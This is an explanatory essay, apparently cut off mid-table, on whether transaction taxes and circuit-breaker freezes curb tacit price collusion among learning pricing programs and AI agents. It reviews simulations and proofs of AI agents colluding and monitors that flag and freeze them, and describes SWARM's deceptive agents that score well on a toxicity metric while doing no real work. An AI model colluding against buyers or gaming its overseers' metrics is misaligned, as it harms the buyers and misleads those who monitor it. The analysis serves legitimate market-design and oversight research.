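# Transaction Taxes and Circuit Breakers Against Collusion Among Automated Traders: What Simulation Studies Can and Cannot Establish

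## Collusion by automated traders and the two proposed remedies

Algorithmic collusion occurs when programs that set prices or trade for their owners settle on terms that cost the other side of the market about as much as a cartel would. The programs can do this without being instructed to and without communicating with each other. Airlines and hotels have used pricing software for decades, and online sellers later adopted it too. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) cites a sample of over 1,600 best-selling Amazon items in which more than a third of the vendors had automated their pricing by 2015.

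The designer of a market that admits such programs, whether an exchange, a shopping site or a platform where AI agents hire one another, can use two remedies that require no proof of an agreement. One is a tax on every trade, and the other is a circuit breaker, a rule that automatically halts trading when a warning sign appears. The designer wants to know whether either remedy makes the programs compete and how much worthwhile trade it prevents.

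### Two sellers who could undercut each other

In the market that Calvano and colleagues simulated, two sellers of similar products set their prices simultaneously in each round. Each unit costs 1 to make. A seller who raises its price loses some customers to its rival, while others stop buying. The profits below are per hundred potential customers, calculated from the study's demand formula.

Each seller earns about 22 a round if both charge 1.47, and about 34 if both charge 1.93. But a seller who drops to 1.66 while the other stays at 1.93 earns 41 that round and leaves the rival with 20. In a single round, then, the high price cannot last, because each seller does better by cutting. The incentive to cut disappears only at 1.47, where neither can gain by changing its price alone. This is the Nash benchmark, in which each seller's choice is the best reply to the other's. The monopoly benchmark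 is the price that maximizes their joint profit, here 1.93.

When the sellers compete repeatedly, one who undercuts gains 7 once but loses about 11 in every later round if the rival responds by charging 1.47 from then on. Two sellers who both expect this may keep the high price without ever discussing it, provided each gives future profit enough weight (economists call the minimum weight the critical discount factor). This is called tacit collusion. Collusion is explicit when sellers meet and agree to fix the price. Competition law is designed to catch such meetings and applies much less to two firms that merely watch each other's prices.

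Collusion in the broad sense covers both cases: it is conduct by which several participants jointly gain at the expense of others in the market, with or without an agreement. To measure how far a pair of sellers has got, researchers place its profit on a scale between the two benchmarks:

profit index = (observed profit − Nash profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − Nash profit)

An index of zero means full competition and one means a perfect cartel. A seller earning 32 in the market above scores about 0.85. Simulated sellers usually choose from a short list of prices, and if the list skips the exact Nash price, even perfectly competitive sellers can score 0.12 by rounding up. Some studies also apply the formula to prices, which gives quite different scores. Profit hardly changes near the monopoly price, so a price two-thirds of the way from the Nash price to the monopoly price already brings in about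 86 per cent of the extra profit.

A high score also does not prove that a threat is keeping prices up. Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* describes a proof by Natalie Collina, Eshwar Arunachaleswaran, Aaron Roth and two colleagues. One seller in their model uses a learning algorithm which guarantees that it could not have done better by consistently swapping one of its prices for another. The other ignores its rival and draws prices at random, heavily favouring high ones. Prices end up high, the two profits are nearly equal, and neither seller would gain by changing its method. The second seller cannot threaten the first, because it never reacts to what the first does. Jason Hartline, a computer scientist who works on the same problem, denies that this is collusion, since collusion is "a two-way thing". The neutral term for a price above the Nash price,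 whatever the cause, is "supra-competitive". The cause matters to the choice of remedy, because a measure that works by disrupting mutual threats has none to disrupt in this case.

The collusion discussed so far raises prices and reduces sales. Of every hundred potential customers, 94 buy at the Nash price of 1.47 and 73 at the monopoly price of 1.93. Ring trading instead increases the number of trades, as partners trade with one another more often than they otherwise would to build up a reputation, inflate their volume or move a price. For example, three agents might pass the same item round in a circle, each recording a successful sale. A 5 per cent tax on every trade costs such a ring about 15 per cent of the item's value per lap, so the tax falls directly on the collusive trades. Under the same tax, two sellers colluding at 1.93 would together pay about 7 a round, but so would two sellers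 competing at 1.47, because they sell more units at a lower price. The tax therefore does not single out price collusion, and it tends to raise a price that is already too high.

Freezes differ in a similar way. *Soft-Label Governance for Distributional Safety in Multi-Agent Systems* (Aiersilan and Savitt, 2026) uses unusually frequent dealing between partners to detect collusion in its simulator, SWARM. Two sellers in tacit collusion may never trade with each other, so this method could miss them.

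### The experiment that made the problem concrete

Simulations of these markets use very different kinds of traders. A scripted agent follows fixed rules and does not learn from a tax or a freeze. A Q-learning agent learns by trial and error, keeping a table of estimates of what each action will earn in the long run in each situation. A language-model agent uses a large language model to make decisions based on a written description of the market.

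Calvano and colleagues used Q-learning. Each of their two programs could choose among 15 prices and stored only the last price each side had charged. This made 225 possible situations, so each program kept a table of 3,375 estimated values, one for each price in each situation. After every round a program revised one entry. In the main experiment, the new value was 85 per cent the old estimate and 15 per cent the sum of the profit just earned and the discounted value of the best price in the next situation. The programs chose prices at random at first, and did so less often as time passed. A session ended once neither program's highest-valued price in any situation had changed for 100,000 rounds.

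The profit index averaged 0.85 across 1,000 sessions. It stayed between 0.70 and 0.90 over a wide range of learning settings, and was still 0.64 with three sellers and 0.56 with four. Programs without memory, which cannot punish a rival, earned little more than the rounding of prices would explain. The researchers then forced one trained program to undercut the other for one round. The other program cut its price in response, and in most cases both prices returned to their earlier level after five to seven rounds. Undercutting left the program that did it worse off in more than 95 per cent of cases. Calvano and colleagues interpret this as a learned scheme of reward and punishment, which they consider the difference between collusion and prices that are high by mistake. They presented the result as a proof of concept, since learning took hundreds of thousands of rounds.

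Later work has confirmed the high prices. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, found them in the 1,024 new pairs of programs they trained in the same market, and *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) found them in some runs with faster-learning algorithms. The punishment is still in dispute. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found that the programs react to a price rise much as they do to a cut, and that a well-planned deviation would have raised profits by 17.5 per cent on average.

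### A tax, a freeze and a halt

A transaction tax is a levy on each trade, either a fixed amount or a share of the trade's value. Its best-known advocate, the economist James Tobin, proposed one on currency trades in the 1970s to discourage short-term speculation. A small tax does this because frequent traders pay it more often. At a rate of 0.1 per cent, an investor who buys a currency and sells it a year later pays 0.2 per cent of the sum, while a speculator who buys and sells on each of 250 trading days pays about 50 per cent.

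American stock exchanges introduced circuit breakers after share prices fell by more than a fifth on 19 October 1987. These rules suspend trading when the market drops too far, which gives buyers time to find out what is happening and interrupts selling that drives further selling. Such a trading halt stops everyone from trading in a security or a whole market, whereas a participant freeze bars only one flagged participant for a set time.

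The currency tax and the exchange halt were responses to people trading too much and too fast, not to collusion, and sellers who collude on price trade too little. Of the three instruments, only the participant freeze has a precedent in the fight against cartels, which is debarment from public contracts. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) gives the example of Colas Madagascar, which the World Bank debarred for two years over collusive and fraudulent practices in an airports project.

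### Who proposes them for markets of AI agents

The most prominent recent proposal comes from *Distributional AGI Safety*, a December 2025 paper by Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind. It argues that very general AI capabilities may first appear in a network of limited agents that buy services from one another, and that the rules of this market should therefore help make the system safe. The paper suggests micro-taxes on dealings between agents. When an extra action costs almost nothing, an agent can haggle by brute force or flood a service with requests, and the resulting traffic raises the risk of a flash crash. The paper acknowledges that such taxes have "risks or downsides" but does not discuss them.

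The proposed circuit breakers respond in tiers when a monitor detects warning signs, such as a sudden jump in the number of transactions or one group of agents cornering a resource. The mildest response raises transaction costs for particular fast-moving agents or limits how often they may act. The most severe pauses all non-essential activity until someone has classified the anomaly. The two remedies overlap at the mild end, since raising an agent's transaction costs is in effect a tax that applies only after a warning sign appears.

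Elsewhere in their plan, Tomašev and colleagues cite the Q-learning result and ask for safeguards against tacit collusion. Against colluding agents, they describe analysing the transaction network for circular trades and price-fixing, and imposing penalties such as the loss of a deposit. Citing them as recommending a transaction tax against cartels would therefore be a stretch. They report no trial of any of these measures.

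Idowu and colleagues sort the ways human institutions fight collusion into five families: sanctions, leniency for those who confess or inform, monitoring and auditing, market design, and governance. They then look for a counterpart to each among AI agents. They class the participant freeze as a sanction and call it "hard exclusion". It is harsher than keeping an agent away from valuable business but milder than permanent debarment. They place circuit breakers and the emergency shutdown of a whole system under governance.

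The list does not include a transaction tax. It would fit best under market design, which covers measures that change the terms of trading in advance, because the tax applies to every trade whether or not anyone has colluded. It is easily confused with a fine for collusive prices, which would be a sanction.

A tax works without detecting collusion, so honest traders pay it too. A freeze can spare them, but only if someone picks the right target, and Idowu and colleagues see several obstacles. Agents with similar designs or training data may act alike without coordinating. Even when agents do coordinate, it can be hard to tell which one is responsible. And an owner can replace a frozen program with a slightly altered copy at almost no cost. Tomašev and colleagues would address this last problem by giving every agent a permanent cryptographic identity tied to a legal owner. Without such identities,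 freezing software may have little effect.

### Counting the cost

Economists measure the loss from a remedy as the fall in total surplus, which is buyers' gains plus sellers' profits plus tax revenue. A buyer's gain is the most she would have paid minus the price. When a trade goes ahead despite a tax, the tax transfers money from the buyer and seller to the treasury, and total surplus does not change. But a tax that prevents a trade eliminates the surplus that trade would have created. Suppose a customer values a unit at 1.50 and it costs 1.00 to make. At a price of 1.47 she buys it, and the trade creates 0.50 of surplus. If a tax pushes the price to 1.56, she does not buy it, and that 0.50 is lost.

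The table gives the size of these effects in the same two-seller market, again per hundred potential customers per round. In the taxed rows, each unit carries a tax of 0.10 and the sellers adjust their prices to it. In the last row, a freeze has removed one seller and the remaining seller charges the monopoly price.

| Situation | Price | Units sold | Buyers' gains | Sellers' profits | Tax revenue | Total surplus |
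|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 1.47 | 94 | 71.5 | 44.6 | 0 | 116.1 |
| Full collusion | 1.93 | 73 | 32.7 | 67.5 | 0 | 100.2 |
| Competition with tax | 1.56 | 92 | 63.1 | 42.6 | 9.2 | 114.9 |
| Full collusion with tax | 1.95 | 71 | 30.7 | 60.3 | 7.1 | 98.1 |
| One seller frozen | 1.80 | 69 | 29.1 | 55.2 | 0 | 84.3 |

Collusion costs buyers about 39. Sellers gain 23 of that, and the other 16 is lost because fewer sales take place. When sellers compete, the tax costs buyers and sellers a little over 10 in total, and all but 1.2 of that becomes revenue. The tax would be well worth its cost if it ended the collusion, but it would add to the loss if sellers kept colluding.

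The freeze does much more harm while it lasts. The remaining seller charges less than the cartel did, but total surplus is well below its level under collusion because customers who preferred the missing product must take the other one or go without. In a market this small, a freeze can make up for that loss only if it lowers prices after it ends or if the threat of it discourages collusion beforehand.

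## What economic theory predicts for a tax and for a freeze

Tacit collusion lasts only while a seller who undercuts the others would lose more profit later than it would gain immediately, so a remedy works only if it makes the gain larger than the loss. A tax on every trade has little effect because it reduces both in nearly the same proportion. A freeze can make collusion much easier or much harder to sustain, depending on which sellers it stops and how often it stops honest ones.

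### How patient the sellers must be

In this example, two sellers of identical goods each decide how many units to bring to market in each round, which economists call Cournot competition. The price is 100 minus the total quantity, and each unit costs 40 to make. These numbers, and the results calculated from them below, are illustrative and do not come from any published study.

If each seller chooses the best quantity given the other's, both bring 20 units, the price is 60, and each earns 400, which is the Nash benchmark. If both brought only 15 units, the price would rise to 70 and each would earn 450. But a seller whose rival brings 15 units does best by bringing 22.5. The price then falls to 62.50, and that seller earns 506.25 while the rival earns 337.50.

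Suppose each seller brings 15 units as long as the other has always done so, and otherwise brings 20 for ever. Undercutting then gains a seller 56.25 once and loses it 50 in every later round. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the discount factor, which is the value today of one unit of profit a round from now. If the factor is δ, a loss of 50 in every future round is worth 50δ/(1 − δ) today. Setting this equal to 56.25 gives the critical discount factor:

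(506.25 − 450) ÷ (506.25 − 400) = 56.25 ÷ 106.25 = 9/17, or about 0.53

This threshold is easy to clear for programs that trade often. At an interest rate of 5 per cent a year, a seller that acts once a day has a discount factor of 0.9999 from one round to the next. If the market also has a one-in-ten chance of closing for good after each round, the factor is still about 0.9. A remedy that raised the threshold from 0.53 to 0.55 would therefore stop very few of these programs from colluding.

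The threshold also depends on the punishment. Azacis and Collie (2018), in *Taxation and the sustainability of collusion*, consider a harsher one, in which both sellers flood the market for one round after any deviation and then resume colluding. In the example, each would bring 25 units, which lowers the price to 50 and each seller's profit to 250. If either seller refuses to take part, the punishment starts again. With this threat, the critical discount factor is only 9/32, or about 0.28.

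Sellers who are less patient than the threshold requires can still collude on a milder restriction, which gives them less temptation to cheat. By Azacis and Collie's formula, sellers with a discount factor of 0.3 who rely on the permanent punishment could hold the price at about 65.50, a little over halfway from the competitive price to the cartel price.

### Why a uniform tax leaves the threshold unchanged

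If the market operator charges a tax of 6 on every unit sold, the sellers' cost per unit rises from 40 to 46. Competing sellers then sell 18 units each, and the price rises from 60 to 64. Colluding sellers sell 13.5 units each, and the price rises from 70 to 73.

| Per round | No tax | Tax of 6 per unit |
|---|---|---|
| Profit of each seller, competing | 400 | 324 |
| Profit of each seller, colluding | 450 | 364.50 |
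| Profit of a seller who undercuts | 506.25 | 410.06 |
| Critical discount factor | 9/17 | 9/17 |
| Tax revenue, competing | 0 | 216 |
| Tax revenue, colluding | 0 | 162 |
| Total surplus, competing | 1,600 | 1,512 |
| Total surplus, colluding | 1,350 | 1,255.50 |

Each of the three profits falls to 81 per cent of its former level, because all three depend on the same gap. This gap, g, is the difference between the 100 that the keenest buyer would pay and the seller's cost per unit including tax. A competing seller earns g²/9, a colluding seller g²/8 and an undercutting seller 9g²/64. The tax reduces g from 60 to 54, but g² appears in every term of the formula for the critical discount factor and cancels out. It therefore stays at 9/17 for any tax below 60, the level at which trade stops.

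The tax has other effects that slightly favour the cartel. Colluders sell less, so they pay 162 a round in tax, while competitors would pay 216. The tax also reduces total surplus by more under collusion (94.50) than under competition (88). It eliminates three trades under collusion instead of four, but each lost trade is worth more because the cartel has already priced out the buyers who value the product least.

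Market operators often charge a percentage instead of a fixed sum. Azacis and Collie show that when sellers have the same constant unit cost, every percentage tax has an equivalent per-unit tax that leads to the same prices and the same critical discount factor, whatever the shape of the demand curve. In the example, a tax of 15 per cent on the seller's price matches the tax of 6 per unit. The percentage tax raises more money (257 a round from colluders and 301 from competitors) because it also falls on the sellers' margin. They add that the equivalence also holds for sellers of differing products who compete on price.

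### Where the neutrality fails

The table assumes that the two sellers have equal costs and that the demand curve is a straight line. If either assumption fails, a tax can change the critical discount factor. For example, if the price is the square of 10 minus total quantity, the most any buyer will pay is still 100, but the tax no longer reduces all profits by the same proportion. With the same unit cost of 40, a tax of 6 then raises the critical discount factor from 0.524 to 0.525.

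If the cost of an extra unit rises with output, a percentage tax makes collusion slightly easier, but a per-unit tax still has no effect as long as demand is a straight line. For sellers whose cost of an extra unit rises by 1 with each unit they make, Azacis and Collie's formula gives a critical discount factor of 0.516 without a tax and 0.515 with a 15 per cent tax, and no tax rate could bring it below one half. When they combined rising costs with a squared demand curve, the ranking of the two taxes reversed.

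Colombo and Labrecciosa (2013) concluded that relying more on percentage taxes makes collusion easier whether sellers choose prices or quantities, and that per-unit taxes might therefore be better for welfare. Azacis and Collie object that the size of the tax change in this comparison depends on the price, which differs depending on whether sellers are colluding, one is undercutting the others, or they are punishing each other. To apply such a change, a government would need to know beforehand that a seller was about to undercut, and changing the tax would warn the other sellers.

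Unequal costs make collusion harder to sustain, and a tax adds to this effect. *Taxation and the Sustainability of Collusion with Asymmetric Costs* (Turner, 2020) models two sellers of identical goods who compete on price, one with lower costs than the other. The low-cost seller has more reason to abandon the collusive price, since it earns more by undercutting and still makes a profit in the price war that follows. A tax leaves a smaller margin to share, so the cost difference matters more, and a percentage tax also widens that difference. Suppose buyers will pay up to 100 and the unit costs are 30 and 36. By Turner's formula, the critical discount factor is 0.547 without a tax, 0.552 with a tax of 6 per unit, and 0.560 with the percentage tax that leads to the same competitive price. If the costs are equal, it is one half whatever the tax.

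Fixed costs make no difference as long as both sellers stay in the market, because they lower all three profits by the same amount. But a tax can make it impossible for both to stay. With a fixed cost of 350 a round, competing sellers in the running example make a profit of 50 each before the tax and lose 26 each after it. The tax would drive one of them out, and the other would then charge the monopoly price. Colluding sellers would still make 14.50 each after the tax, so both could stay.

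Of these exceptions, only exit has a large effect, and it leaves buyers worse off. The others move the threshold by thousandths, or at most a few hundredths, which is too little to affect sellers whose discount factor is 0.9 or more. In theory, then, a designer has little reason to expect a uniform tax to end price collusion, and good reason to expect it to raise prices further.

### Why ring trading is different

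A tax has much more effect on ring trading, because there the collusion consists of extra trades. Suppose the two sellers also sell units back and forth to each other to improve their sales records. These sales create no surplus, so the partners gain only what the extra entries in their records are worth to them later. Without a tax a sale costs them nothing, so they will make it if the entry has any value, but a tax of 6 deters them unless the entry is worth more than 6. A hundred sham sales a round would cost the pair 600 in tax, most of the 648 it earns by competing for real customers.

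Under a percentage tax, a ring that wants a large number of recorded sales can keep its tax low by trading something cheap. At a rate of 5 per cent, a hundred sales at a price of 1 cost it only 5 in tax. A fixed charge per trade prevents this, but it falls most heavily on honest traders who deal in small sums. A ring that wants to inflate the money value of its sales cannot avoid a percentage tax by trading something cheap, since the tax grows with the recorded value.

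Neither form stops every ring. If a good record wins a seller many later customers, adding a single sham sale to that record may be worth far more than the tax. The tax is useful when a sham sale is worth less to the ring than an ordinary sale is to an honest buyer and seller. A designer would have to estimate both values to set the rate.

### What a freeze has to achieve

Courts find it hard to forbid tacit collusion even when they recognise it. *Regulating Collusion* (Chassang and Ortner, 2022), a review of the economics and the law, cites the American judge Stephen Breyer's point that a court can hardly order a firm to set its prices without regard to how its competitors are likely to react. A freeze can work without any order about prices, as long as it makes collusion less profitable than competition.

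Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, state a condition for this, which they go on to use in an experiment with language-model sellers:

probability of detection × loss from the sanction ≥ gain from collusion per round

The loss includes fines and the profit the seller forgoes while suspended. In the running example, each seller gains 50 a round by colluding. If a monitor catches colluders in 5 per cent of rounds, the sanction must cost each of them at least 1,000, or two and a half rounds of competitive profit.

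A participant freeze may fail to impose any loss. If the operator freezes one of the two sellers, the other has the market to itself. It brings 30 units, charges 70 and earns 900, which is what the pair earned together by colluding. If the freezes then alternate between the two, each seller still averages 450 a round and buyers still pay the same price. The sellers no longer need to threaten each other, because the frozen one cannot undercut. If two honest sellers set off the monitor by mistake, the freeze would raise their joint profit from 800 to 900.

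The result is this extreme only because the goods are identical. In the earlier market with differentiated products, the remaining seller earned 55.2, compared with 67.5 for the cartel and 44.6 for the competing pair. A freeze in that market lowers the colluders' joint profit but still leaves it above the competitive level. A seller that expects always to be the one frozen has reason to stop colluding, since it would lose its whole profit each time. But if the monitor is equally likely to pick either partner, the expected loss in the identical-goods market is zero.

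### How long a joint freeze must last

A freeze that stops both sellers does impose a loss. Suppose it lasts L rounds, and the monitor flags the market with probability p in a round when the sellers collude and with probability q when they compete. For every round of trading, colluders then spend pL rounds at a standstill on average, so their profit over the long run is 450/(1 + pL) a round. For competitors it is 400/(1 + qL). Patient sellers prefer to compete when

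450/(1 + pL) < 400/(1 + qL)

With p at 0.05 and q at 0.01, a three-round freeze is slightly too short to deter collusion, because colluders still average 391 and competitors 388. With a four-round freeze, colluders earn less than competitors, at 375 against 385. A market without collusion is then frozen 3.8 per cent of the time and loses that share of its surplus, about 62 a round. The tax cost the same market 88 a round and did not stop collusion.

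These figures depend heavily on the rate of false alarms.

| Chance of a false alarm per round | Shortest freeze that deters | Surplus an honest market loses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 rounds | 0% |
| 0.01 | 4 rounds | 3.8% |
| 0.02 | 5 rounds | 9.1% |
| 0.03 | 8 rounds | 19.4% |
| 0.04 | 26 rounds | 51.0% |
| 0.045 | none | – |

The last row follows because longer freezes help only if the monitor flags colluders often enough, relative to competitors, for the ratio p/q to exceed the ratio of the two profits, 450/400. Below that, a longer freeze takes more from honest sellers than from colluders and makes competition even less attractive. The ratio could easily be too low if the monitor mostly detects similar behaviour and honest programs also behave alike.

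The calculation also assumes that sellers understand the odds. If they collude anyway, the four-round freeze lowers total surplus from 1,350 to 1,125 a round, a loss of 225 on top of the 250 already lost to the cartel.

### A freeze that protects the cartel

What triggers a freeze matters as much as how long it lasts. Many circuit breakers respond to sudden price falls, and in a cartelised market a sudden fall may mean that a seller has started to compete. Suppose a halt stops all trading for four rounds whenever the price drops by a tenth. A seller who undercuts, taking the price from 70 to 62.50, sets off the halt, so they gain 56.25 and then earn nothing for four rounds. As long as sellers collude, the price is steady and the halt is not triggered, but the threat of it lowers the discount factor they need to keep colluding from 0.53 to 0.11.

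Chassang and Ortner describe the same danger in ordinary enforcement. Citing work by Cyrenne and by Harrington, they note that a cartel could use the threat of a regulatory crackdown to discipline its members. Their answer is to use what they call safe tests, which competing firms pass with near certainty whatever the conditions in their market. A firm fails such a test only when no plausible competitive explanation fits its behaviour. They cite a proof that screening with safe tests neither harms competitive industries nor creates new ways to collude, even when cartels adapt to the tests.

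A safe test brings q close to zero, which puts the designer in the best row of the table above. But it also lowers p, because careful colluders may find behaviour that some competitive explanation fits. Learning programs create another difficulty. Chassang and Ortner count a firm as competitive when each of its prices is the best reply to what it expects from the others, and they warn that a firm may fail this standard through error or mistaken beliefs. A program that tries random prices in order to learn will fail it regularly.

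### Who ends up frozen

If colluders are rare, a monitor with a low rate of false alarms can still freeze more honest participants than colluders. For example, a platform might have 1,000 participants, of whom 50 collude. If the monitor catches 90 per cent of the colluders and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest, it flags 45 colluders and, on average, 47.5 honest participants, so only 48.6 per cent of those it freezes have colluded.

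Chassang and Ortner use two ratios that help explain why this is a problem for some purposes and not for others. The likelihood ratio compares how often the evidence appears when someone is guilty with how often it appears when someone is innocent. Here it is 90 to 5, or 18 to 1. The posterior odds are the odds of guilt given the evidence, and they also depend on how common colluders were to begin with. Multiplying 18 to 1 by the prior odds of 50 to 950 gives posterior odds of about 0.95 to 1.

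A participant deciding whether to collude responds to the likelihood ratio, which is how much more likely a freeze becomes if it colludes. This ratio does not depend on how many others collude. Courts use the posterior odds, meaning the odds of collusion given the evidence. In Chassang and Ortner's rough translation, the ordinary civil standard requires odds of at least 1 to 1, "clear and convincing" evidence about 2 to 1, and a criminal conviction about 10 to 1. The monitor falls just short of the ordinary civil standard. It would have to cut its false alarm rate from 5 per cent to 2.4 per cent to meet the "clear and convincing" standard, and to below 0.5 per cent to meet the criminal one.

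As the freeze deters more colluders, a frozen participant is less likely to be guilty. If only 10 of the 50 colluders continue, the same monitor flags 9 colluders and 49.5 honest participants, so only about 15 per cent of those frozen are guilty. An operator that insists on probable guilt in each case would then have to stop using the monitor, and collusion would become attractive again. Chassang and Ortner think antitrust enforcement may go through a similar cycle of strict and lax periods. An operator can avoid the cycle by committing in advance to freeze on a given signal, but it must then accept that many honest participants will lose business, and perhaps compensate them.

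Honest participants may also change their behaviour to avoid triggering the monitor. Chassang and Ortner call this the chilling effect, and give the example of a firm that abandons the aggressive pricing it would have used to win market share. The calculations above include the trades that honest sellers lose during a freeze, but not the price cuts they never make for fear of one.

### High prices without threats

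All of these predictions assume that sellers weigh a gain now against a punishment later, but learning programs may reach high prices another way. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) contains the proof described earlier, in which one seller learns and the other ignores its rival. In the paper's model, two sellers with no costs compete for a single buyer, who takes the lower price. They choose from evenly spaced prices up to 1, which is also the monopoly price. In a single round, competition brings the price almost to zero, and to at most 0.02 when there are a hundred possible prices.

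Arunachaleswaran and colleagues show that the average price stays at a substantial fraction of the monopoly price, and both sellers share in the profit, under two conditions. The first seller uses a no-regret algorithm, which in the long run earns at least as much as the best single fixed price would have earned. The second seller uses any method that earns it at least as much as drawing prices at random. The result holds however finely spaced the possible prices are.

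In the argument, the second seller can choose to draw every price equally often. A learner that charges 0.50 against this seller wins the sale about half the time and earns about 0.25 a round, so it will not settle on a price below 0.20, where it could never earn that much. The random seller therefore makes a profit whenever its own draw falls below the learner's price. Any method that does at least as well must also bring in a substantial profit, and in this market the average price is the sum of the two sellers' profits. The proof guarantees an average price of only about 1 per cent of the monopoly price. But when Arunachaleswaran and colleagues calculated the second seller's best random mix of a hundred possible prices, the average price was about 0.73.

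This result involves no threats, so the critical discount factor does not affect it. A percentage tax would take the same share of both sellers' revenue and, because the model has no costs, would not change any best reply.

A freeze would need a different warning sign. Jason Hartline, the computer scientist who denies that this is collusion, told Quanta Magazine that he would permit only algorithms with which a seller cannot gain by consistently swapping one of its prices for another. He and his students have devised a way to check for this without seeing the code. In the market above, this check would flag the seller that draws prices at random. But freezing that seller would leave the learner alone in the market, able to raise the price from 0.73 to 1. The check could also catch sellers who are merely bad at pricing, and Aaron Roth, who co-wrote the proof, pointed out that this has never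 been illegal.

Arunachaleswaran and colleagues also prove that prices become competitive if both sellers use a common type of no-regret algorithm that responds to the rival's average past behaviour. However, with only 20 possible prices, the theorem's upper limit on how long this takes is more than 10⁷⁸ rounds. Programs may well reach the competitive price much sooner, but the theorem does not guarantee this within the life of any real market.

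## Simulations with scripted agents

The predictions above concern sellers who compare an immediate gain with a later loss. Scripted agents don't make this comparison, so a simulation built from them can show how a transaction tax or circuit breaker affects the flow of trade, but not whether it discourages collusion.

Aiersilan and Savitt varied a transaction tax and a circuit breaker in their simulator SWARM, using scripted agents. The tax lowered the agents' earnings and made the average interaction slightly more harmful. The circuit breaker, a participant freeze, made the average interaction less harmful at one of the five settings they tried, and it reduced trade considerably. Neither result reveals much about collusion, because the agents probably included no colluding group and the simulator's measures would not register a price set by a cartel.

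### How the simulator scores an interaction

At each step of a run, one agent proposes an interaction to another, which may accept or refuse. Every interaction is either beneficial or harmful, but nobody in the simulated market can observe which. The simulator therefore estimates the probability p that it is beneficial from four signals, each on a scale from −1 to 1:

- task progress, which measures how well the job itself went;
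- rework, which starts at 1 and falls with each round of corrections;
- verification, which starts at 1 and falls with each failed check or misuse of a tool;
- engagement, which measures whether the other party became more or less involved.

Task progress has a weight of 0.4 in the combined score and the others 0.2 each. Aiersilan and Savitt give it double weight because they regard it as the only direct measure of an outcome. A standard S-shaped curve then converts the score into a probability:

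p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−2 × score))

"Toxicity" is the average of 1 − p over all the interactions that agents accepted. The examples below are calculated from the formula, assuming that every check was passed.

| Interaction | Task progress | Rounds of rework | Engagement | p | 1 − p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good work, right first time | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.19 |
| Good work after one correction | 0.8 | 1 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.29 |
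| Mediocre work after one correction | 0.4 | 1 | 0 | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| No work, but a delighted customer | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.77 | 0.23 |

The last row resembles the behavior of the simulator's deceptive agents, which achieve nothing but avoid rework and keep the other party engaged. These agents can get a better toxicity score than an honest agent that needed one correction, so toxicity measures how bad an interaction looks, which may differ from how bad it is.

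The toxicity scale is also narrower than it seems, running from 0.12 for a perfect interaction to 0.88 for the worst possible one. In an appendix, Aiersilan and Savitt report an average p of 0.742 for honest agents (a toxicity of about 0.26) and 0.098 for adversarial agents. The stated formula cannot produce a p below 0.119, so some setting behind those averages must differ from the published ones.

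Aiersilan and Savitt acknowledge that they did not calibrate the conversion against outcomes labelled by people, so a toxicity of 0.30 does not mean that 30 per cent of interactions did harm. On the project's summary page, SWARM's *System-Wide Assessment of Risk in Multi-agent Systems*, a score above 0.3 counts as a sign of "serious problems", but the ordinary population already scores 0.300 with no tax and no freeze.

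### How the tax and the freeze enter

An interaction's expected surplus is p times the gain if it is beneficial, minus (1 − p) times the loss if it is harmful. The two parties share this equally. The payoff of the agent that proposed the interaction is then:

half the surplus − payment to the other party − governance costs − ρ × expected harm to outsiders + reputation bonus

The other party's payoff has the same form, except that this party receives the payment. Here ρ is the share of the outside harm that each party must pay for. The published settings list such a charge in only one of the seven scenarios, so in the other six outsiders bear the harm and the agents' payoffs don't include it.

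Suppose that an interaction goes well with probability p = 0.7. It gains 2.5 if it goes well. If it goes badly, it loses 1.5 and does 3 of harm to outsiders. The expected surplus is 1.30, so each party earns 0.65 on average before costs, while outsiders lose 0.90 on average.

The tax is one of the governance costs. In the paper, it applies to the payment between the two parties, who split the tax in a fixed ratio. SWARM's summary page describes it as a percentage of payoffs. These two taxes could have quite different effects, but no one receives the money in either version.

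The circuit breaker freezes an individual agent once its recent toxicity exceeds a threshold or it has committed too many violations. The paper does not state how many violations are allowed or how long a freeze lasts. This is a serious omission, since the length of a freeze largely determines whether it could deter anyone.

Aiersilan and Savitt ran every setting with five seeds, and each run lasted 20 epochs of 15 steps. Their "strict governance" scenario combines all four measures: a 10 per cent tax, a freeze threshold of 0.35, random audits of a quarter of interactions, and a 15 per cent loss of reputation each epoch. The scenario has seven agents: three honest ones, two opportunists that pursue quick profit, one deceiver, and one adversary that tries to do harm.

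The tax and freeze sweeps appear to have used this same population. The results for a 10 per cent tax, a threshold of 0.35 and a 25 per cent audit rate are identical to the last digit, and their welfare of 108.50 matches the strict scenario's. Aiersilan and Savitt evidently varied one policy at a time and kept the others at their strict settings. If so, every run in the tax sweep also had a tight freeze, and every run in the freeze sweep also had a 10 per cent tax.

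### What "welfare" leaves out

Aiersilan and Savitt give no formula for welfare, but another of their experiments indicates what it measures. They raised ρ in steps from 0 to 1, so that more of the harm agents did was deducted from their payoffs. Toxicity stayed at 0.3150 throughout, while welfare fell linearly from 262 to −68. The agents evidently behaved the same way at every step, and only the deduction changed. Welfare must therefore be the sum of the agents' own payoffs, or something very close to it.

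The welfare measure therefore leaves out harm to outsiders unless the agents are charged for it, so a less honest population can score higher. The summary page reports that populations with only 20 per cent honest agents achieved 55 per cent higher welfare than fully honest ones. SWARM describes this as a "measurement artifact" that disappears once ρ reaches 0.5.

That is also the level at which each party pays for half the harm, so together they pay for all of it. At ρ = 1 each pays for all of it, so the harm is deducted twice. Aiersilan and Savitt conclude from the negative welfare figure at ρ = 1 that full charging makes the market unsustainable, but welfare was still positive, at 97, with the harm deducted once.

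The other consequence is that a tax payment counts as a pure loss. SWARM's welfare measure leaves out tax revenue, which total surplus includes, so it exaggerates the cost of the tax.

### A higher tax, less welfare and no more safety

The last column of the table is a rough correction with the tax revenue added back, assuming the tax is a percentage of payoffs, as described on the summary page.

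| Tax rate | Toxicity | Reported welfare | Welfare plus revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.294 | 136.15 | 136.2 |
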